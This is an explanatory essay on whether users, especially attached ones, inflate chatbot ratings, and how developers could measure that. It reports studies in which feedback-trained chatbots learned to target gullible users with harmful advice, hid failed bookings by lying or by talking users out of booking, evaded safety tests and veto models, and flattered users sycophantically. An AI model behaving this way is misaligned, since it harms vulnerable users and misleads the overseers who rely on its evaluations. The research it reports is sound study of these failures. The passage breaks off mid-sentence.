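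Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to identify them. One example used two versions of a restaurant owner called Mateo, who had shouted at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife. Both versions sent the same message and differed only in the character traits in their profiles. The chatbot encouraged the independent Mateo to look for the causes of his anger, but told the gullible one that his staff and family were weak and that he should yell at them more.

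The developer of such a chatbot might not notice anything wrong. Gameable users' average rating rose from 4.3 to 6.5, while other users' average rose from 6.8 to 7.1. When 2% of users are gameable, the overall average rises from about 6.7 to 7.1, and nearly nine-tenths of that increase comes from users the chatbot treated well.

A chatbot trained only on gameable users was rated 8.6 by those users and 1.4 by the others. No single way of behaving pleased both groups, so the chatbot could get the highest ratings only by telling them apart.

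The chatbot could also learn to target gameable users without a profile that called them gullible. In further experiments, half the users were gameable, and the researchers varied the clues. In one, the profiles differed only in whether users liked red or blue, and the chatbot learned to target gameable users faster than when the profiles described them as gullible. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another, there were no profiles and both groups opened with the same messages, so the chatbot had to judge from the user's next reply. It often made mistakes, but behaved harmfully in about 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

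The experiment demonstrates targeted manipulation but not collusion, because these users weren't lenient and gave high ratings only to replies they liked. The result with favourite colours suggests that training can teach a system to use any detectable trait that predicts what a user will reward. Months of affectionate messages should be at least as easy to detect as a favourite colour. Nobody appears to have run the experiment with simulated users who inflate their ratings for the system's sake, although this would only require changing the instructions to the model that plays them.

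Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the settings were unrealistic, because the booking tool always failed and users who took a harmful risk always enjoyed it. But they argue that the results matter if even a small fraction of real users reward harmful replies. This is reasonable, since 2% of a hundred million users is two million people. However, in the main experiments user feedback was the only source of reward, whereas developers such as OpenAI and Meta combine it with rewards for other qualities.

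### Safety data and a second model's veto

The researchers first tried to prevent the harm by mixing ordinary safety training into every round, using existing collections of good and bad answers. This made little difference in therapy-talk, even when safety data made up three-quarters of the training material.

It did make the chatbot look safer. On a standard toxicity test, the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic answer in 25 attempts fell from 12% before any of this training to 4%. The chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Nothing in the test questions marked the person asking as gameable, so they did not trigger the chatbot's misbehavior.

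The second approach was a veto, in which another model, GPT-4o-mini, screened the conversations before training and removed any it classified as harmful. The researchers tried giving it a general instruction, a list of principles or a five-point scale for harm. They also tried training the chatbot to avoid the vetoed replies instead of discarding them. Vetoes often reduced the harm but never reliably eliminated it, and no version was clearly the best.

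In the booking-assistance task, the veto stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking. When it couldn't get tickets for a film festival, it told the user that reading subtitles for several films could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. This may be harder to correct than the lie, because a user who stays home may never learn that the tool failed. Asking users again a month later would expose a false booking but probably not the bad advice.

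The veto failed for different reasons in different settings. In booking-assistance and action-advice, GPT-4o-mini missed many of the subtler nudges, even though the researchers had told it that booking users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive. In therapy-talk and political-questions, it caught most of the harmful replies, but the chatbot still learned to produce them from the borderline replies that remained. Perhaps the more indulgent of these still got higher ratings, and the chatbot went further in the same direction.

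Carroll compares this to a game of whack-a-mole. As long as imperfect feedback rewards manipulation, a system can learn a subtler form when one is removed. If a developer deleted every conversation in which a bot said it hoped for five stars, the bot could still learn to tell users how much it loves their evenings together.

### What real users' ratings add

The closest test with real users comes from Han and colleagues at Meta. They compared a version trained without predicted hearts with two versions that gave predicted hearts a moderate or a large weight. The moderate-weight version received 9.7% more hearts. The large-weight version received 28% more, but its helpfulness score from a separate reward model fell by 16%.

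The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, but the share of its replies containing "bye" also rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and in some conversations it said goodbye in every reply. Nobody had asked for this, and it is hard to see how it would help anyone. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have received a heart, because people often give hearts at the end of a conversation.

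Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. This would fit with the idea that training had taught the chatbot to appeal to the users readiest to be generous. A simpler explanation is that a cheerful tone matters more in a conversation about a breakup than in one about tax. The results compare topics rather than users, so they can't show whether the chatbot treated fond users differently.

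*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A language model graded each relevant conversation for "disempowerment potential", its potential to distort the user's beliefs or take over their moral judgements or personal decisions. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual in conversations graded moderate or severe. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle received one of these grades, compared with less than 1% of those about software. These grades were also more common among users who showed signs of emotional attachment.

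Sycophantic agreement was the most common way Claude risked distorting a user's view of reality. Users asked Claude to confirm a belief, it did, and they built on the answer. Severe cases were rare, at about one in 1,300 conversations. The study can't show whether attached users gave higher ratings than they thought the conversations deserved, and many were probably sincerely pleased. Either way, the result is worrying for a developer who trains on thumbs-up ratings, because the reward would favour these conversations over healthier ones.

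There is also some anecdotal evidence. Williams and colleagues noticed that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something very harmful happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. However, these are companion apps, which may attract more vulnerable people to begin with.

Other research suggests that ratings may be less responsible for sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at every saved training stage in models whose whole training process is public. Sycophancy seemed to arise mainly before the models learned from anyone's preferences, while they were learning from ordinary text and then from example answers. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), earlier evidence was mixed. One analysis found that agreeing with the user's views was among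 the best predictors of which answers people preferred. Another study found sycophancy in models that hadn't yet had any preference training, but the finding did not replicate on OpenAI's models.

A chatbot's flattery therefore doesn't prove that its users' ratings taught it to flatter. But ratings can spread a habit they didn't create. In the example of the letters, one draft in a hundred contained the affectionate remark before anyone rated it. If a model has learned some flattery from ordinary text, there are more flattering responses for ratings to reinforce. Preference training for public models also usually relies on annotators, and a model generally has no information about the annotator who will judge its response. It can learn what pleases annotators on average, but it can't single out the lenient ones as it could with its own users.

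### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic update shows what can happen when a company adds thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of a product people already use. According to OpenAI, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The chatbots trained on simulated users behaved similarly, but more extremely.

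The new reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down was one of several changes, including others meant to improve the model's use of memory and give it more recent data. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial by itself. But a model in training responds to a weighted mixture of rewards, so adding a new one can weaken the influence of the others even if nobody changes them. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, blamed "short-term feedback" and admitted to neglecting how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

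The company's checks missed the problem. Its standard tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy. The A/B test in effect measured whether users liked the model, and the new reward had trained the model to be liked, so a good result was weaker evidence than it seemed. As a first fix, OpenAI changed the model's instructions the night before it began withdrawing the update.

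The update also combined a reward from user feedback with stored information about each user, two conditions that had made targeting possible in the simulations. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. It did not report that the model had singled out any group of users. It also has not published a comparison with the same update trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. Some users were attached to GPT-4o, as the later protests at its withdrawal showed, but it is unknown whether they gave a disproportionate share of the ratings.

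Afterwards, the company added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and promised to block launches over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let interested users try some models early and give feedback. This may catch problems sooner, but people who volunteer to test a chatbot probably like it more than most users do.

### Who rates and who leaves

Volunteers are an obvious example of a more general problem, which is that the people who rate a chatbot may be unlike the people who use it. Suppose 10% of users are attached and rate ten times as often as the rest. For every 100 users, the 10 attached ones supply 100 ratings in the time that the other 90 supply 90. They therefore account for 100 out of 190 ratings, or about 53%. In general, if a share p of users is attached and they rate k times as often as the others, their share of the ratings is

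pk / (pk + 1 − p)

The tenfold difference is invented, and there seems to be no published estimate of the real difference. But Han and colleagues found that hearts cluster in conversations they label "AI bonding", which suggests some difference exists.

This can change which version of a chatbot a developer chooses. Suppose a more affectionate manner raises attached users' ratings by half a star and lowers everyone else's by 0.3. The average change is a loss of about 0.2 stars across all users but a gain of about 0.1 across all ratings submitted. Going by the average rating, the developer would adopt a manner that nine in ten users like less, even if everyone rated honestly. If the attached users are also lenient, the apparent gain is larger still.

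The imbalance grows as users leave. Suppose attached users give an average of 4.8 stars and other users give 3.5. Each month, 2% of the attached users and 20% of the others stop using the chatbot, and nobody new joins.

| | At the start | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Attached share of users | 10% | 27% |
| Attached share of ratings | 53% | 79% |
| Average rating | 4.2 | 4.5 |

The average rises by 0.3 stars although the chatbot hasn't changed and no one has changed their mind. If everyone who ever tried it had rated it once, the average would be 3.6. New users slow the rise but don't stop it. If the same number of people joined every month and one in ten became attached, attached users would eventually supply about 92% of the ratings.

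Training can then turn this into a cycle. A reward model trained on the sixth month's ratings learns mostly from attached users, so the next version suits them better and may drive more of the others away. The simulations by Williams and colleagues left this out because they kept the mix of users fixed. In a real product, the users who rated the indulgent chatbot 1.4 out of 10 would probably have quit, which would have raised its average rating.

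Some dissatisfied users press thumbs-down before they leave, which warns the developer. In Meta's data, new users whose first-day share of thumbs-down was ten percentage points higher had 7% lower odds of still being active in the second week. But once users leave, they can't object to later versions.

An A/B test only partly solves this. Even if the two groups start out alike, one version may drive away more of its critics, leaving a friendlier group of raters by the third week. Checking ratings against retention (how many users come back) doesn't solve it either. Attached users both rate highly and return, so attachment alone could make ratings look like a good predictor of satisfaction.

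## When a generous rating is an honest one

Someone who trusts the ratings could reply that attached users are simply satisfied. They enjoy talking to their chatbots, and a rating box exists to find that out. The argument runs as follows:

1. A rating box asks how the user found the conversation.
2. The attached user found it good.
3. Her high rating is therefore accurate.
4. An accurate rating gives the developer nothing to correct.

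This argument doesn't justify the five stars for the landlord letter, because that user thought the letter was worth three. It does apply to someone who sincerely enjoyed herself. Suppose on another evening she tells her bot about a quarrel with her sister. The bot takes her side, they talk for an hour, and she gives the conversation five stars.

### What the rating box asks

Some systems have users rate their experience. Alexa Prize users rated how they felt about speaking with the socialbot again, and a user who is attached to it can honestly answer five. A bare thumbs-up doesn't specify what the user is rating. In its summary of research on Claude's ratings, for example, Anthropic describes the thumbs buttons only as a way to provide feedback. A user might press thumbs-up because the answer was correct, because it cheered her up or because she wanted to say thank you.

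People can distinguish how engaging a system is from how helpful it is when asked about each separately. In a month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, friendliness raised ratings for engagement but not for helpfulness, a difference that a single thumbs button would have hidden.

It is usually safe to conclude that the attached user found the conversation good, since she knows better than anyone whether she enjoyed it. But her attachment doesn't prove it, because some people in that trial came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Her five-star rating doesn't prove it either. If she would have given four stars had she known that nobody acts on ratings, she gave the fifth to help the bot.

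### Enjoyment, quality and benefit

Suppose she did enjoy the evening as much as her five stars suggest. If asked, she would give the advice three, because the bot never considered her sister's side. The conversation might deserve a two for how much it helped her, since she put off calling her sister and the quarrel got worse.

| What the developer takes the five stars to measure | Accurate score | Error |
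|---|---|---|
| How much she enjoyed the conversation | 5 | None |
| How good the advice was | 3 | 2 stars too high |
| How much the conversation helped her | 2 | 3 stars too high |

If she thought the box was for rating her enjoyment, her five stars were an accurate report. A developer who takes them as praise for the advice is mistaken, but the question was unclear, and a clearer one would correct the mistake. She misreported only if she knew the box was for rating the advice and gave five stars anyway.

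Asking users about quality doesn't always help, because they can be sincerely wrong about it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had 800 Americans discuss a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. People who got the endorsing version were about 25% surer that they had been right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. In this experiment and two others with imagined conflicts, participants rated the endorsing answers roughly 9–15% higher in quality. They often called the endorsing chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest".

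Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so the endorsement may have been good advice for some participants. But random assignment should have put about as many people who were in the wrong in each group, so the extra certainty came from the chatbot rather than the facts of the quarrels. The reason the quality ratings differed is less clear. Participants may have been rewarding the praise or punishing the criticism, and the experiments had no neutral chatbot to compare the others with, partly because people often took neutral answers as agreement.

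It is even harder to tell from a rating whether the user benefited. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the friendly versions improved people's mood during conversations by about 2.5 points out of 100 compared with cold versions, but brought no lasting benefit. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), participants who used a sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it over three weeks. They also reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than people who used a neutral chatbot, although they did not spend measurably less time with others.

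The evidence over longer periods is mostly correlational. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of the companion platform Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through it, lower wellbeing. The study corrected statistically for dropouts, but it could not randomly assign anyone to a year of companionship, and people whose lives were getting worse may have had more reason to keep talking to a bot. Five-star ratings might come from users who benefit as well as from users who become lonelier. According to the research that *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) reviews, companions can relieve loneliness in the moment and leave isolated people feeling heard, while heavy, dependent use can make loneliness worse.

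### Half a million ratings of Claude

*Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and three co-authors, offers the most direct evidence on what kind of conversation users reward. It found that some worrying conversations received more thumbs-ups than usual. This finding comes from 563,612 interactions that users rated between October 2024 and November 2025, a separate sample from the 1.5 million ordinary conversations. About 80% of the ratings were thumbs-up.

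The researchers call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions go against her values. A conversation has disempowerment potential if it could lead to any of these, whether or not it does. They compare this to a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicine and much of what the patient knows about her own health. A good doctor doesn't disempower the patient, but still has the potential to.

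The grades for this potential ran from none to severe. For beliefs, a moderate case might involve Claude going along with a questionable claim, and a severe one might involve it confirming a delusion. For actions, the scale runs up to users who hand over many decisions in different parts of their lives. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret.

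| What the conversation contained | Thumbs-up rate compared with all rated conversations |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe disempowerment potential | Higher |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| Signs that the user had acted against her values | Much lower |
| Signs that the user had made a value judgement that wasn't her own | Much lower |

Users who acted against their values typically sent a romantic partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back and wrote something like "I should have listened to my own intuition". Users who adopted false beliefs mostly kept believing them. Some came to think that the police or intelligence agencies were watching them, and some ended relationships or lost money as a result.

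The low ratings after regret are partly due to the researchers identifying many of these cases by the user's expression of regret. Someone who has just told Claude that it made her do something stupid is unlikely to press thumbs-up. A user who sent a similar message and was pleased with the result couldn't have been identified this way. The finding therefore doesn't show that people generally turn against advice after acting on it.

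The high ratings are also limited as evidence. Users chose whether to rate, and Anthropic thinks they do so more often when a conversation is notably good or bad. The ratings covered whole conversations, so a user may have liked the help with her CV and ignored the remark about her husband. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The researchers reasonably argue that if users noticed and disliked these patterns, the ratings should be lower, but this supports only the weaker conclusion that users often don't notice or don't mind.

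Timing could also explain some of the difference. The thumbs-up rate for all conversations rose from about 73% in December 2024 to 84% in October 2025, and conversations with disempowerment potential became more common over roughly the same period. Suppose these conversations made up 2% of ratings in an early period when 76% of all ratings were thumbs-up, and 5% in a later period with as many ratings, when 83% were. Even if users rated them like any other conversation, their thumbs-up rate would be 81%, compared with 79.5% for the whole sample. The pattern held across topics, but the study doesn't report adjusting for the month. Timing alone could account for a difference of a point or two, but not a large one.

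### Whether a preference model passes it on

Users' approval matters more if training passes it on to the next model, so the researchers also tested a preference model. They had Claude write 3,600 imaginary conversations in which a poor answer could disempower the user, then kept the 360 that most reliably drew disempowering answers from a model instructed to validate and direct people. For each conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers under normal conditions, and another model judged which ones were disempowering.

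The test then used best-of-N sampling, which takes N answers and keeps the one the preference model scores highest. As N grows, disempowering answers should be chosen more often if the preference model favours them and less often if it penalises them. Their share barely changed, so selecting answers with this preference model would neither spread the behaviour much nor remove it.

Anthropic had trained this standard preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, so we can't infer from the result what a reward model trained only on thumbs-ups would do. The prompts were also artificial, and the judging was noisy. The researchers found answers that the judge had classified differently for no apparent reason.

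### The charge of paternalism

In one published example, a parent has turned off the television, a three-year-old is having a tantrum, and the parent must decide whether to hold firm or allow another ten minutes. The researchers compare two answers, both of which recommend holding firm and suggest nearly the same words to say. One gives plain instructions, and the judge classified it as disempowering. The other adds that the parent knows the child best and asks how things are going.

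The preference model gave the plain instructions 1.25 and the gentler answer 0.56. If those scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, raters would choose the plain instructions about two-thirds of the time. A parent with a screaming child might be right to choose them. The researchers picked this pair to illustrate what the model sometimes scores higher, so it isn't typical, but it shows how easily a study can count a sensible preference as a symptom.

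The same complaint applies to companion bots. We believe a reader who says she enjoyed a novel without asking whether it improved her life. A lonely person who has had a pleasant evening talking to one of these bots has gained something, and it is condescending to call her five-star rating an error because a researcher would have preferred her to phone a friend.

*Who's in Charge?* tries to avoid this by using the person's own values as the standard. It does not count relying on someone else's judgement as disempowerment in itself, nor losing a skill one no longer needs, such as navigating by the stars. But the paper acknowledges that a transcript usually doesn't reveal what a user's values are. A language model had to infer from the conversation whether an answer threatened those values, so the objection still partly applies. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* contains the same tension,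 since it tells Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them, and also to give weight to their long-term flourishing.

The charge of paternalism is strong against a developer who takes the bot away for the user's own good, or who marks down her ratings merely because she is attached to it. It is much weaker against a developer who stops treating her enjoyment as evidence that the advice was sound. She keeps her bot, and her five stars still count as a report that she enjoyed the evening. Training on enjoyment doesn't avoid paternalism either, because it also makes a choice on behalf of users. People who want frank advice would get a more agreeable chatbot because other people had enjoyed one.

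### Whether later regret is a fair test

Regret looks like a good way to settle this dispute because it is the user's own judgment. If she sends her sister a harsh message, gives the bot five stars and wishes a week later that she had done neither, nobody has imposed a standard on her. She also knows more by then, including how her sister reacted.

But people also regret good decisions that turned out badly. Someone who sends a kind and honest message to a former partner may get blocked, and may blame the chatbot for what was mostly bad luck. Regret can also depend on when someone asks, since the sender might regret the message after a week and be glad of it after a year.

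A more serious problem is that some users never come to see the harm. Among the 1.5 million ordinary conversations, 0.048% showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and 0.018% showed signs that she had acted against her values. Among detected cases, the harm that users mostly failed to recognise was more than two and a half times as common as the one they often regretted. Many other cases would have gone undetected, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice don't necessarily go back and say so. Under a standard based only on regret, the user who remains convinced that the police are following her would pass, and a chatbot could even be rewarded for keeping her convinced.

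Anthropic's constitution suggests another standard when it says that acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". The user who believes she is under surveillance would presumably withdraw her thumbs-up if she learned that nobody was following her, so her rating fails this test even if she never learns it. But nobody can observe what she would think, so someone has to estimate it. If the estimate mostly reflects the estimator's own values, the standard is again open to the charge of paternalism.

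How much this matters depends on what is in dispute. A developer can often check a belief against the facts without relying on the user's regret. But if a user asks whether to leave her partner, there may be no fact to check, and her own later view is probably the best evidence available. To measure benefit, *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for training language models to improve users' wellbeing, recommends voluntary follow-ups days or weeks later, together with established questionnaires on life satisfaction. It also proposes testing whether repeated conversations increase regret, entrench a belief or deepen reliance. If users regret following a chatbot's advice, the developer has a reason to doubt their earlier ratings, but a lack of regret doesn't show that the ratings were right.

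### What to specify before calling a rating inflated

A developer who calls a five-star rating inflated is comparing it with some other score, and has to say which one. This means specifying what the user was rating (one answer, the whole conversation or the product) and whether the score stands for enjoyment, quality or benefit. The developer must also say what sets the correct score, which could be the user's opinion that evening or a month later, an expert's assessment, or a questionnaire.

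The user gave the conversation about her sister five stars. If the rating is meant to measure how good she thought the advice was that evening, the accurate rating is three, and hers is two stars too high. If it is meant to measure how much she felt that evening she had enjoyed the conversation, five stars isn't inflated. The developer should decide which of these the ratings measure before looking at them. Otherwise a company could treat five stars as a sign of enjoyment when a critic complains about bad advice, and as a sign of quality when it chooses the next model.

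A user misreports only if her rating differs from her own opinion at the time. If she gives advice five stars because she sincerely thinks it deserves them, she is being honest, even if an expert, or she herself a month later, would give it two. Her rating is too high by that other standard, but she didn't misreport.

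## How to measure each part of an inflated rating

Once a developer has decided what a rating should measure, it can ask how much of the inflation comes from the user, how much from the system and how much from the two together. The developer can't tell from a single rating, because a user who gives four stars to three-star work may have been charmed by the system, generous or both. The most direct way to separate the parts is an experiment that switches the system's influence and the user's stake on and off independently.

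### The two-by-two experiment

Suppose a chatbot gives every participant the same letter, which the researchers wrote in advance. With half of the participants, chosen at random, the chatbot courts the user by being affectionate and confiding in her. With the rest it is merely polite. Just before the rating box appears, the researchers tell half of each group that the rating will help decide whether the system stays in service, and the other half that it will have no effect on the system. With the worked model's numbers, the average ratings would be:

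| | Told the rating has no effect | Told the rating affects the system |
|---|---|---|
| System does not court the user | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| System courts the user | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The parts are the same as before: 0.3 stars that the user sincerely believes, 0.2 of her own leniency, and a joint part of 0.5, which statisticians call an interaction:

4.0 − 3.3 − 3.2 + 3.0 = 0.5

This reading assumes that users with no stake report honestly. A user who gives high ratings out of gratitude would inflate her rating in the left-hand column too, and the researchers would mistake her gratitude for sincere belief.

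It is hard to vary the courting without changing anything else. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) used a chatbot instructed to regard whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified. In a rating experiment, that instruction would change the advice as well as the manner, so the groups would be rating different work. The steering vector that Kirk and colleagues used has the same drawback, because it also made the model more sycophantic, but it is harder for users to override. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, models given only written instructions shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. With either method, the letter itself has to stay the same across groups.

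Varying the stake has better precedent. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) had 657 people listen to songs on a custom music player. They told half that their behaviour would shape personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that it would help show what the general population likes. Everyone heard randomly chosen songs, yet the two groups behaved differently on almost every measure. A few sentences of instruction can therefore change how people give feedback.

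Those listeners wanted better recommendations for themselves, whereas an attached user wants to help the system. *The consequences of AI training on human decision making* describes a more similar case. Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. People who thought their choices would train an AI changed their behaviour to teach it to be fair, even when they could not benefit directly from the training.

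The instruction should also make clear who gains. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, researchers told some participants that a machine's winnings went to its programmer, others that they went to an uninvolved person, and others that the machine kept them. A user told only that her rating "matters" might rate generously for the engineers' sake. The simplest way to make the instruction true is to use one set of ratings in the decision and leave out the other.

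### How many people it takes

Let n be the number of people in each of the four groups and σ the standard deviation of their ratings. Each group's average has variance σ²/n. The joint part combines four independent averages, so its variance is 4σ²/n. Its standard error, the typical size of its chance error, is therefore 2σ/√n.

For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% level, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Of these, 1.96 are needed to reach the significance threshold and another 0.84 to make four results in five exceed it. With a standard deviation of 1 and a joint part of 0.5,

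0.5 = 2.8 × 2/√n

√n = 5.6/0.5 = 11.2

n = 125.4

The experiment therefore needs 126 people per group, or 504 in total. If the joint part were only a quarter of a star, the experiment would need four times as many.

It takes far fewer people to detect that courting raises ratings at all. Courting adds 0.3 stars without the stake and 0.8 with it, an average of 0.55. The standard error of that average is σ/√n, so about 26 people per group would be enough. But a study of that size would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting the joint part.

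Such studies are common. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* reports that the median chance of detecting an interaction of typical size was 18% across 159 recent psychology studies. A significant result from a study that small is also likely to exaggerate the effect. In a simulation for *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) with a 10% chance of detection, the significant estimates averaged more than three times the true effect.

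Researchers can reduce the number of participants they need in two ways. Because the theory predicts a positive joint part, they can commit in advance to a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in that direction and needs about 99 people per group. They can also have everyone rate another piece of work before the courting starts and adjust for how generous each person usually is. If those early ratings correlate at 0.6 with the later ones, this adjustment alone reduces the original 126 people per group to about 81.

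*How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* found a larger gain from putting each participant through both conditions of one factor. That would be risky for the stake, because a user who first hears that her rating can save the system may stay generous after hearing that it can't. According to Government Technology, participants in the ultimatum game returned two or three days later and played as before, although the researchers had told them that they were no longer training an AI.

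### What breaks the design

Some users who are told that their rating has no effect won't believe it. If 40% don't, the values in the left-hand column of the table rise from 3.0 to 3.08 and from 3.3 to 3.58. The joint part shrinks to 0.3, and the part that users seem to believe sincerely grows from 0.3 to 0.5. The researchers would then mistake some of the collusion for manipulation, and they would need 349 people per group to detect the remaining joint part.

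Researchers can ask participants afterwards what they thought their rating would do, but they shouldn't simply exclude those who didn't believe the instruction that nothing depends on it. A bot that seems to care about its future may make that instruction hard to believe, so excluding disbelievers could remove different kinds of people from the courted and uncourted groups. The bot's courting also shouldn't mention ratings or shutdown, because that would contradict the instruction. Other participants will miss the instruction entirely. Cen and colleagues excluded 50 of 722 people for failing at least two attention checks.

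Attachment from before the study causes a different problem. If a developer recruits a companion bot's existing users, removing the bot's expressions of affection for one evening won't remove the leniency those users already have, and the joint part can appear to be zero, as in the worked model. Recruiting people who are new to the chatbot avoids this, although they may bring habits from other systems. A third of the participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year.

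Newcomers also need time to become attached. At the end of that trial, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The odds of staying to say goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, and the chatbot's friendliness affected the choice only after a month. The researchers did not assign people to the two lengths at random, but the result suggests that a single-session experiment would miss most of the effect. The goodbye is also a useful measure of attachment because, unlike a generous answer on a questionnaire, it takes extra time.

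The effect of dropouts depends on why they leave. Suppose courting annoys a fifth of users into quitting, and they would have rated the letter one star below their group's average. The averages of both courted groups rise by 0.25, so courting seems to add 0.55 stars of sincere belief instead of 0.3. The joint part is still 0.5, because the two errors cancel. If these users quit only when they are both courted and told about the stake, perhaps because they feel pressured, only that group's average rises, and the joint part comes out at 0.75.

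Giving the instruction just before the rating leaves little time for anyone to quit because of it. Paying participants also helps keep them in the study. Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour with bonuses for completed weeks, and 91% of those who began the conversations finished the month, with no difference between versions of the chatbot. A developer testing an ordinary product can't expect completion rates that high or that similar across versions.

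### Evidence without an experiment

A developer that can't run the experiment may still be able to approximate its four groups. The user's ordinary rating corresponds to the 4.0 group. A private rating that she believes can't affect the system corresponds to the 3.3 group, and a rating she gives after a long period away from the system corresponds to the 3.2 group. An outsider who reads the transcript has no bond and no stake, so their rating corresponds to the 3.0 group.

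These substitutes are much weaker than random assignment because each can differ from the ordinary rating for an innocent reason, and any such difference changes the measured joint part by the same amount. If outsiders underrate the letter by 0.3 because they don't know the landlord, the measured joint part falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

Outsiders should rate the transcript without seeing the user's score. If the user gives five stars and the outsiders give three, the user may be lenient, but she may also know better than they do what she needed. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested AI agents on tasks for simulated users, and the simulated user, which had the full request, distinguished successes from failures better than an outside judge. Outsiders can also misread enjoyment. In *Human-Robot Interaction Conversational User Enjoyment Scale (HRI CUES)* (2024), annotators overestimated how much one participant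 had enjoyed talking to a robot, apparently because the participant laughed off its failures.

Outsiders also disagree with each other. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), pairs of annotators judged which of two systems would satisfy a user more, with the option of rating them about the same. They agreed only 47% of the time. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) reports a single-annotator reliability of 0.30 for satisfaction and 0.15 for rapport, on a scale where 1 is perfectly consistent. Averaging several annotators raised these figures to 0.69 and 0.47. Outsiders are therefore less reliable about rapport, the warmth that matters most here, than about satisfaction.

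A developer can average out such noise over many transcripts, but averaging doesn't make up for the context outsiders lack. The developer could check whether the gap between users' and outsiders' ratings is wider for attached users than for others. But a bot with months of memories may write letters that suit an attached user in ways no outsider can see.

A gap between private and visible ratings is informative only if the developer specifies who can see each rating. If a user thinks the developer can see her private rating but the bot can't, she has the same stake in inflating it, so the gap measures only her politeness to the bot. An independent survey that never reports individual scores to the developer would be a better test.

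The innocent explanation is that people behave differently when someone is watching. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), researchers told some participants that a member of the team would review how they used an AI's recommendations. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, these participants switched to its answer about 7 percentage points less often than the control group, which switched 79% of the time, even though their pay depended only on performance. The experiment studied how people use AI, not how they rate it, but similar embarrassment could make someone rate a companion bot lower in public than in private, which would hide her leniency.

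Asking a user to rate the same letter again after a month away from the bot tests whether her generosity fades with the bot's influence. But her rating may also fall because she has learned that the landlord refused her request, or because she has tried a better chatbot. Novelty also wears off without any break, as it did with the friendly versions in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. A rating that stays high could still be lenient, because a user who misses her bot may become more protective of it.

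Unusually uniform scores are the easiest sign to look for, but they don't correspond to any of the four groups. A user who gives five stars to everything may be rating the system instead of its work, and in the same-computer experiments the researchers treated similar answers as a sign of politeness. She may also be easy to please. Papangelis, Chartier and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations*, found that more agreeable people were more likely to give a conversational agent high ratings. The system may also be consistently good, or she may rate it only when she is delighted.

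The developer can test some of these explanations. If she gives five stars to code that doesn't run, consistent quality can't be the reason. If she is just as generous to systems she has barely used, a generous temperament is more likely than loyalty to one bot.

### An audit for stressed annotators

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose an audit for a related problem, in which the rater's state affects what she rewards. They focus on the stress of paid annotators rather than the fondness of users. They suspect that annotators under prolonged strain start to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional comfort, and that training passes this preference on to the model.

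Their argument that more data wouldn't solve the problem also applies to fond users. Suppose a share f of the judgements comes from people in the altered state, which raises their chance of choosing the comforting answer by δ. The overall chance then rises by fδ, however many people take part. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a 50–50 choice becomes 53–47 in favour of the comforting answer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this gives that answer a lead of 0.12 points in the reward model. The values of f and δ are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

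The audit examines what models write and does not measure the raters themselves. It uses 200 prompts, divided equally between trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases, with at least five answers to each from every model. For each answer, software would measure features such as:

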